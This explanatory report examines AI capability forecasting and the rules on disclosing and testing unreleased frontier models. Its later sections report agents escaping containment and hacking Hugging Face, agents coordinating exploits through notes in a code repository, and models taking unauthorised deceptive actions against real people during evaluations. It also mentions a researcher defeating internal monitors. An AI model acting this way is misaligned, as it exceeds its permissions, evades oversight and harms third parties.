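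The break may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. It used a small set of text from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this affected the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but accepts that it is possible. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

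### From loss to benchmark scores

A lab can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his article was a reply to Pachocki's. His objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from the article, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

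| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four, but it scored 12 points below o3. The loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, while the score rose by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which fits SemiAnalysis's report that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used GPT-4o as their base. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

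Reinforcement learning also has regularities. Microsoft AI reports sustained log-linear improvement, meaning that the score rises by about the same amount each time computing power is multiplied by a fixed factor. In OpenAI's charts for o1, letting the model think for 100 times as long raised its score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. The line for training was half as steep, so the same gain from training alone would take 10,000 times the computing power. A lab can extend such a line during a run, but it can't use the line to predict the discovery of a better training method.

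Loss is also a poor way for outsiders to compare labs. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token without making them more capable. A company could also manipulate its models' loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every word containing a Z.

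### Why an ability can appear suddenly

Suppose an agent must complete 50 steps in a row and one mistake ruins the task. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish about 8% of tasks (0.95^50). At 99% per step it will finish 61%, and at 99.9% it will finish 95%. Someone testing only single steps would see a modest upgrade from 95% to 99%, even though the agent had gone from nearly useless to fairly useful on whole tasks.

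By the same arithmetic, a small gain in reliability lets agents take on much longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At 99%, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to a fifth lets the agent complete tasks about five times as long at the same success rate.

Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. They can notice and repair mistakes, but they may also fail at the same kind of step every time, so the steps aren't independent. The formula shows how smooth progress can produce a sudden change, but it is unreliable for predicting when one will happen.

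Researchers have argued about such changes since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. On arithmetic problems, for example, models failed almost completely up to a certain size and then began to succeed. Wei and colleagues thought nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. If a test accepts only a perfect answer, a model that gets four digits out of five right scores the same as one that gets none. When they gave partial credit, the curves became smooth. In one large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities showed up under two scoring methods that give no credit for near misses.

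This result gives forecasters something to track before a model succeeds. It is less reassuring for network defenders, for whom only the all-or-nothing score matters, because an attack that gets nearly all the way in still fails. Partial credit also doesn't remove every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing on some tests until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value.

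GPT-4 offered some evidence that a model's abilities can be forecast and some that they can't. OpenAI predicted its success rate on a set of coding problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But GPT-4 also did very well on a test of whether a model judges a past bet by its odds or by its result, where earlier models had done worse as they got larger.

### How accurately trends predict scores

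A straight line through past scores can work surprisingly well. Epoch AI's trend line for its general index, extended from June 2026, reaches about 165.3 on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 166, so the line was wrong by less than a month of progress. (Epoch had fitted it to data from two days before the release.)

That result was better than one should usually expect. Epoch's 90% interval for a record-setting model in June ran from 2.6 months behind the line to 4.2 months ahead of it. Since the big labs release a new flagship about every two months, the uncertainty is larger than the normal gain from one model to the next. The line is accurate enough for planning a year ahead, but not for predicting whether the next release will be a capability jump. It also doesn't help predict gains in individual fields, and Astra's gains varied a lot between them.

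Predicting how agents will do on a particular test is harder. In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods by checking them against 38 existing models. They then forecast scores for the beginning of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. They expected 87% from the best agents and 54% from agents with simple supporting software. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led with about 81%, and it scored about 74% in a deliberately simple agent. The forecast was about 6 points too high for the best agents and, if the simple agents are comparable, about 20 points too low for the others. The model apparently depended much less on its supporting software than the forecasters had expected.

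Small errors in a growth rate become large forecasting errors within a year. In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling every seven months. It noted that the pace since 2024 might be faster, but it had only six models to base this on. It later estimated a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released in 2025. A two-hour horizon would grow to 6.6 hours after a year at the slower rate and to 21.5 hours at the faster one.

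Epoch AI has also had to revise its trend. It once estimated that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, but it now estimates that the growth rate more than doubled in September of that year.

### How labs forecast in practice

A lab can predict a finished model's abilities much better from tests on checkpoints than from any trend line, but the test results come late. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and then required staff to run the model only in more secure research environments. The company had been running training experiments with models of this class since at least 20 July, so it worked with Astra for at least 18 days without protections it later decided were necessary.

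Labs use safety margins to give themselves time to react, setting the warning threshold below the level of ability they are worried about. Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, required new tests each time effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give warning at least a sixfold increase in effective computing power before the dangerous level, so that a model that had just passed one round would still be below that level at the next.

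This works only if ability follows computing power predictably. That relationship can fail, as it did when the Sonnet models gained 10 points with almost no change in loss. In 2024 Anthropic added a second trigger, six months of accumulated improvements to a model after pretraining. But any margin based on normal progress is least adequate when a model's abilities jump. A lab that allowed for four months of progress would have had enough margin for almost every recent release, but far too little for Mythos Preview, which was seven months ahead in hacking.

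Outside evaluators also try to anticipate later models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its GPT-5 evaluation as covering the risk from near-future models as well as GPT-5 itself. If the evaluation's conclusion holds for the next few months, evaluators don't have to repeat the evaluation for every small upgrade.

Sometimes a model becomes too capable for existing tests to measure. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous research. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher. The employees knew the work and had used the model, so their opinion has some value. But 16 colleagues are a small sample, and they might not notice a gradual change until well after it mattered.

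### Measuring how much research AI does

Labs now also track how much of their research is done by AI. If AI makes researchers faster, the next model will arrive sooner than expected from the old trend, so these measures could give early warning of a change in the trend.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, whose standard for leading a project may differ from that of the people involved. Another Anthropic test measured whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's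 judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in October 2025 Altman predicted OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

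OpenAI supported this with figures from mid-August, when its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The typical researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. But eWeek rightly notes that these figures measure how much work researchers hand over, not how many of them an agent could replace. An agent can run all night without producing anything useful. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

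It is unclear how much a productivity gain speeds up progress. Anthropic's view is that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which would mean making staff about 40 times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. Redwood guesses that a fivefold gain in the speed of labour would be enough.

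Later evidence favours the lower number. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. In November, METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, about 80% of it due to AI, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff are unlikely to have been 30 or 40 times as productive by then, so doubling the speed of research probably requires a much smaller productivity gain than Anthropic had thought. However, METR was measuring progress on well-specified tasks, which may exaggerate the overall speed-up.

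### What governments expected

Governments have mostly forecast by extending trends. The UK AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. It estimated that the length of the hacking tasks they could complete was doubling about every eight months.

An official who extrapolated that rate would have expected models to complete tasks about 40% longer by April 2026. Mythos Preview, announced that month, was well beyond that. The institute had correctly predicted the direction and warned that progress was fast, but its trend gave no reason to expect seven months of progress at once.

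The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 was more cautious. Its experts thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at the current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. This range fairly reflected what was known at the time, but it was too broad to be much use to a ministry deciding how many security engineers to hire. The report also aged quickly, as Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model within two days of its publication, and Mythos Preview followed two months later.

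In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed a simulated multi-step attack unaided. That summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, going well outside the task they had been given. Whether the hack counts as an "advanced" attack is debatable, but the centre had clearly expected such capabilities to arrive later.

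### How dated forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% chance from superforecasters, 8.6% from experts | 2022 | OpenAI's model reached the gold standard in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI writes 90% of code in three to six months (Dario Amodei) | March 2025 | More than 80% at Anthropic itself in May 2026 | Too fast |
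| The time horizon doubles every seven months (METR) | March 2025 | Four leading models arrived one to three months early | Too slow |
| Automated research intern by September 2026 (Altman) | October 2025 | OpenAI declared the target met on 6 September 2026 | On time |
| ARC-AGI-3 lasts about a year (François Chollet, its creator) | About March 2026 | Astra scored 99.9% about six months later | Too slow |

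Most of these outcomes need qualification. The 80% figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, covers code merged into the company's codebase. Amodei's forecast was about code in general, where the share was presumably lower, so he was further off than the table suggests. Even an accurate forecast would have been a poor guide to productivity. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose code is 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of very low value.

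The four models that beat METR's trend were o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*. The comparison includes only public models, so the labs may have reached those levels even earlier.

Altman's forecast came true on time, but his own company wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. Whether Chollet's forecast came true depends on the software used to run the test. Willison notes that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with the test's default software. By the second score, the test could still measure some further progress.

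Forecasters seem to have underestimated progress mainly on tests with clear answers, and to have expected AI to take over ordinary work sooner than it has. That would make sense if, as Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind*, current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. But the pattern is weak. Pimpale and colleagues overestimated how well the best agents would do on a test with clear answers, and people tend to remember the most dramatic misses, so a representative sample of forecasts might look less one-sided.

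### Whether insiders were surprised too

For outsiders, the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 was a sharp break in the trend, but OpenAI had expected it for more than a year. Pachocki writes that in mid-2023 a research project called RLSlow gave the company confidence that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than people in their lifetime. Outsiders were surprised largely because OpenAI had not disclosed this work, although the researchers could hardly have known in 2023 what the finished models would score.

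Outsiders also learned late that pretraining loss had started to fall faster. The change began with models released in early 2026, but OpenAI didn't publish the data until late November. For nine months, people outside the company were extrapolating from a trend that OpenAI knew no longer held.

But labs don't foresee everything. Pachocki says OpenAI's largest training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and that they are getting harder to interpret as the models improve. OpenAI tried the Navier–Stokes problem partly because of a rumour. Three months before the Riemann proof, Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to one. Full access would not settle every question either. METR saw Anthropic's confidential evidence on the pace of its research and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

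A lab often knows that a jump is coming without knowing what the new model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's loss data by pointing out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki more or less agrees. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He also warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

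## What labs disclose about models they have not released

Labs knew about several recent jumps long before outsiders did, so outsiders would forecast better if labs told them more about unreleased models. A lab can disclose information about a model publicly, report it confidentially to a regulator, or let selected experts examine the model and publish some of their findings.

It also matters whether a lab discloses what a model can do or only that it exists. OpenAI disclosed that its gold-medal model existed but said little about what it could do outside the contest. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results when it announced Mythos Preview.

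Knowing that a stronger unreleased model exists helps forecasters even without details, because it shows that the public trend line is out of date, but a bank preparing for attacks needs to know what the model can do.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, which AGORA archives as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), treats released and unreleased models very differently.

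A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, its results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or escaping control.

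The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a model used only by the lab's staff needs no public report. A staged release needs one even if only a few partners get access, unless that access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. This exemption may be hard to apply when early customers are both testing a model and using it for their own work.

One of SB 53's two main requirements for internal use is that large developers publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from such use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework describes the lab's procedures but not any particular model.

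The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public, but legislators removed that requirement. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

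Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed amendments in March to align it with California's law. The two laws now define a frontier model, deployment and catastrophic risk in almost the same way.

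New York is somewhat stricter about timing. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, a developer needs a new state office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Large developers must also register with the state, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November. A company must give its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and renew the filing every two years, but the act doesn't require it to list its models. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a lab could perhaps keep an internal model outside the act by confining it to another state.

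Illinois has enacted a frontier-AI law as well, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the earliest depends on a model's training rather than its release. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that level or the developer knows that it will. Labs plan the computing for a large run in advance, so the notification can be due before training ends.

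A notification reveals that a model exists and roughly how much computing went into it, but little about what it can do. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

The detailed duties are in the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must have a safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and must give a copy to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The Model Report, which is much more detailed and includes evaluation results, is due only when the model goes on the market. It must describe how the lab has used the model, including any use in developing or evaluating other models. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model's internal use, but usually only after the lab has been using it for months.

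It is unclear whether these duties cover a model that never goes on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, argues that they often do. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a developer that builds its own model into an AI system and puts that system into service has in effect put the model on the market. Most internal models need tools and connections to company systems, so most would count as being on the market.

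But the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lab could claim this exemption for a research model, but a regulator could respond that a model writing the training code for the next product is essential to that product. Geography is also a problem, because a model used only by staff in San Francisco may not be in service in the EU.

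### The federal reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly had a reporting duty better suited to unreleased models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, certain powerful models, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations that California later adopted. These companies had to tell the federal government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of adversarial safety tests.

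These reporting requirements applied whether or not the developer sold the model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports that covered plans for the following six months, but it never finalized the rule. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that required the reports. The current federal arrangement, Executive Order 14409, uses a classified threshold, so outsiders can't work out which unreleased models it covers.

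### A model used for three months and never released

Suppose a large American lab starts using a new model on 1 February 2027 and replaces it with a better one on 30 April. The lab never gives outsiders access, and no serious incident occurs. Some of its staff work in New York, and it reports to both states at the end of each calendar quarter.

| Rules | What the public learns | What officials learn | When officials learn it |
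|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nothing about this model | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | 31 March or 30 June, or later if the lab has chosen a longer schedule |
| RAISE Act | Nothing about this model | Much the same | The same dates, unless the state agrees to others |
| EU AI Act and Code | Possibly its name on a list | That the model exists, if the Act covers it, but no Model Report | Within two weeks of knowing the run will pass 10^25 operations, so possibly in 2026 |
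| 2023 US order (revoked) | Nothing | Training plans, security measures and safety test results | From the planning stage onwards |

Even on 31 March, the American summaries might contain little about the model, because neither state prescribes their contents and a lab could assess all its internal models together without describing the newest one. If the lab finished its assessment in April, officials would first read about the model in June, two months after it was retired. A lab that reported to California every six months could cause the same delay even if it finished its assessment in January.

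The EU could learn about the model earliest but would find out the least about what the model can do. It might learn nothing if the lab decided that the Act didn't apply and nobody challenged that decision.

Quarterly reports are slow compared with the pace of new models. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes model on 8 September 2026, soon after training began. If the company reports to California at the end of each quarter, the public learned about the model three weeks before the state was due to get a summary.

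### Why the rules miss internal models

Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and EU rules with a proposed federal law and found three structural gaps that affect internal models.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a lab to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how many staff use the model, how much computing power it uses, or how much the lab relies on the results. The federal bill has a different problem, because its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once the developer made the model available outside the company.

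The rules also leave a gap because they rely on assessments at particular moments, while internal models change continuously. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a lab assesses in January and then retrains, connects to new tools and gives new work throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, even though each change was small enough for the lab to call immaterial. The EU's Code handles this better by requiring an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, though the developer still decides which changes are material.

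Regulators still lack information about unreleased models. Customers, researchers and journalists produce information about a model only once it is on sale, and a regulator can't demand documents about a model it doesn't know exists. New York's register will identify the companies but not their models. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them.

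Employees may therefore be the only people who can reveal a violation. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. But the legislature dropped contractors from that protection, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duties on what a model does, such as whether it has access to sensitive systems or does work the lab depends on. This would target the risk well, but regulators would have to rely on the lab's own description of what the model does. A threshold based on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to check, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

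### SB 53's first year

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Under California's SB 53, an unreleased model can break into another company without the lab having to report it to the state, because the break-in may not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have accepted his broader bill two years earlier.

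*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November by Scott Singer and twelve colleagues, is mainly guidance for officials on making SB 53 work, so it is weak evidence about how well labs have complied. Singer and colleagues see the law as a response to a dilemma, because acting early may lock in bad rules but waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which governments can check and use to write better rules. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned.

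Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but want California to do more in three areas. It needs more capacity to evaluate models, it must make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and it has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The Hugging Face case supports their point about incidents. The first of these is probably the most important for unreleased models, because at the moment the state does a lot of trusting and has few means of verifying. (Some of the contributors have since moved to Anthropic, or to the state office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well but aren't entirely detached from it.)

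California has started to go further. In September, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the governor's office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

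SB 53 also requires yearly public reports on critical safety incidents from January 2027, with the details anonymised. If the Hugging Face hack was too minor to count, the first report may contain very little.

### What a fuller report would contain

Existing laws leave labs to decide what to write about their internal models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Jacob Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of information:

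| Category | Examples | Main benefits | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model differs from public ones; its scores on tests of AI research; how much of the lab's computing it uses | Outsiders can spot capability jumps and see how quickly the lab is automating research | Rivals learn about new training runs and may speed up; testing takes time and computing |
| Usage | Which tasks it does; how long it works without human direction; how many changes to the training system a person reviews | Outsiders can judge how serious an internal accident could be | Reveals the lab's working methods; weak supervision may attract criticism |
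| Safety mitigations | How the lab monitors the model; whether anyone has tried to defeat the monitoring | Experts can find weaknesses, and others have more reason to trust the safeguards | Attackers or a misaligned model could use the details to avoid detection |
| Governance | Who has access; which uses the lab forbids; how staff report problems | Outsiders can judge whether insiders could misuse the model | Labs may avoid looking for problems, or excuse weak rules by pointing to weaker ones elsewhere |

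Charnock and colleagues think labs that can't answer every question should start with four. How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones? What safeguards are in place? Which worrying behaviours does the lab monitor, and how will it respond to them? What share of changes to the training system does a human expert review?

The question about capabilities would help forecasters most. A lab could answer, for example, that its best internal model scored eight points above its public one on Epoch's index and was much better at hacking. This would reveal a jump without explaining how the lab achieved it. Charnock and colleagues also suggest reporting scores on two benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but note that the best models may be close to saturating them.

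Under the proposal, labs would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. One way to define a significant change is as anything that undermines the lab's previous argument that its internal use is safe. A capability jump would then require a full new report, while a lab with little to add could mostly reaffirm the old one. The three-month model in the example above would probably prompt a report in February. That is a clear improvement on a fixed quarterly schedule, though the lab would still decide when its old argument no longer held.

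### What labs already publish

Labs voluntarily disclose some information in all four categories. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statements that it used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of development, and that staff reported being four times as productive with it on average. Anthropic also described testing the model's alignment for 24 hours before giving staff general access. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models, and has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

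System cards contain many such details, but labs usually publish a card only when the model goes on sale, and by then they may have a better model. Mythos Preview was an exception, because Anthropic published its documentation but never put the model on general sale.

Risk reports can cover models that have no release date. For one report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR internal documents and answered its questions. Separately, METR's David Rein spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that a written description of the systems would probably not have revealed.

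METR's report on internal models at four labs went further, but it came out at least seven weeks after the period it covered. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a new flagship model. The report was good evidence about the spring's unreleased models, but readers could infer little from it about those the labs had when it came out.

Labs have the most discretion over disclosing incidents, because few incidents meet the legal definitions. Labs do sometimes publish unflattering facts. OpenAI, for example, chose to disclose that its staff had used Astra for a time without the protections it later required. Outsiders can't tell how many similar episodes labs leave out.

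### The case against fuller disclosure

The most common objection is that reports would expose trade secrets. A lab's training methods and private tests are expensive to develop, and a government office could leak them or have to release them under transparency laws. Kwon and Casper accept this concern as legitimate, but point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle confidential information. Both states exempt internal-use reports from public-records requests. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing the reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators, which may be a safe way to do so.

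Every extra copy is still another chance for a leak. The objection is therefore fairly strong against disclosing training methods and test data, but much weaker against disclosing that a model exists and roughly how capable it is.

Disclosure could also help attackers. A detailed description of a monitoring system may show them how to avoid it, and thieves who learn of a powerful internal model will know it is worth stealing. Charnock and colleagues respond that labs can safely publish more about how they train a model to behave well than about the systems that catch it misbehaving. They would give the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted experts. This solves most of the problem, but the experts' computers would then need good security too.

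The worry about racing is harder to answer. If a lab announces that it has moved much of its computing to internal research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. This sort of reaction is realistic, since the Navier–Stokes run began with rumours about another group's results. But those rumours were wrong, and no disclosure rule caused them. An accurate announcement might have caused a smaller reaction. Confidential reports would avoid most of the danger, but they would leave the public and other labs to rely on rumour.

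Reporting duties could discourage labs from looking for problems, because a lab that finds none has nothing embarrassing to report. SB 53 may add to this incentive, since it requires a summary of "any assessment" and a lab that assesses less has less to summarize. The law partly counteracts this by requiring labs to publish an assessment procedure and follow it. Charnock and colleagues think confidential reviews would make labs more willing to be open.

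Other critics, including Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), argue that transparency alone is not enough, even though SB 53 makes companies legally accountable for their own commitments. This criticism is serious for internal models. If California's emergency office learned from a quarterly summary that a lab was using a very dangerous model, it would have no power under SB 53 to order the lab to stop.

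The office would also have to take the lab's word for what the model could do. Charnock and colleagues admit that reports are hard to verify without access to the models, but think labs have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later count against them. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The written record and the ban should deter outright lies, but they are less useful when a report is vague or a lab has honestly underestimated its model. In those cases, someone outside the lab has to test the model.

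## Testing a model before it is released

Pre-deployment assessment happens before a model goes into use, but labs now release models in stages, so a single test shortly before launch comes too late for some of the people a model could harm. A lab can run tests at three points, and each has a different purpose:

| Test before | Who gets the model next | What testers need to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
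| Internal use | The lab's staff and the agents they run | Whether the model might damage the lab's systems or get out of them | Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before giving staff general access |
| Staged release | Selected organisations | What the model can do without safeguards, and who can be trusted with it | Experts tested GPT-6 Astra without safeguards |
| General release | Any customer | Whether the safeguards hold against people trying to get round them | Outside testers tried to make Claude Fable 5 misbehave |

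Outsiders are least involved in testing before internal use, although that is when some of the worst accidents have begun. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) relays two OpenAI researchers' account of how the Hugging Face hack started. In early May, agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model were struggling with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal code repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A test just before the model's release would have come too late to prevent the hack.

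### What testers get and what a pass can show

Testers would ideally test the exact version that customers will get, but that version exists only at the end of development. Testing an earlier checkpoint leaves more time to act on the results, though further training may change the model.

Testers also need the safeguards off, which can be dangerous. UK AISI turned off key cyber safeguards and allowed internet access in its July 2026 evaluations of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute is now building stricter network controls and live monitoring.

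A model that breaks into a test network even once has shown that it can. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too few attempts. Astra did far better on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own software than with standard software, so testers who have only the standard kind could badly underestimate a model.

The number of attempts matters more than one might expect. Suppose testers make n independent attempts and all of them fail. The highest success rate p that is still consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is given by:

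(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For ten attempts p is 26%, for 100 it is 3%, and for 1,000 it is 0.3%. But if the model's success rate is at that upper limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring that chance down to 5%, the testers would need to make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker.

Testers can do somewhat better by recording how far each failed attempt got, since a model that nearly succeeds will probably succeed soon. Still, a pass shows only that the testers didn't get the model to do something dangerous with the tools and budget they had.

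### How Mythos led to an executive order

The Trump administration took a largely hands-off approach to AI until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes Mythos as the first model to set off a panic, and reports that by early May the White House was considering an executive order. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) also traces the order to fears that models like Mythos could threaten national security and the economy.

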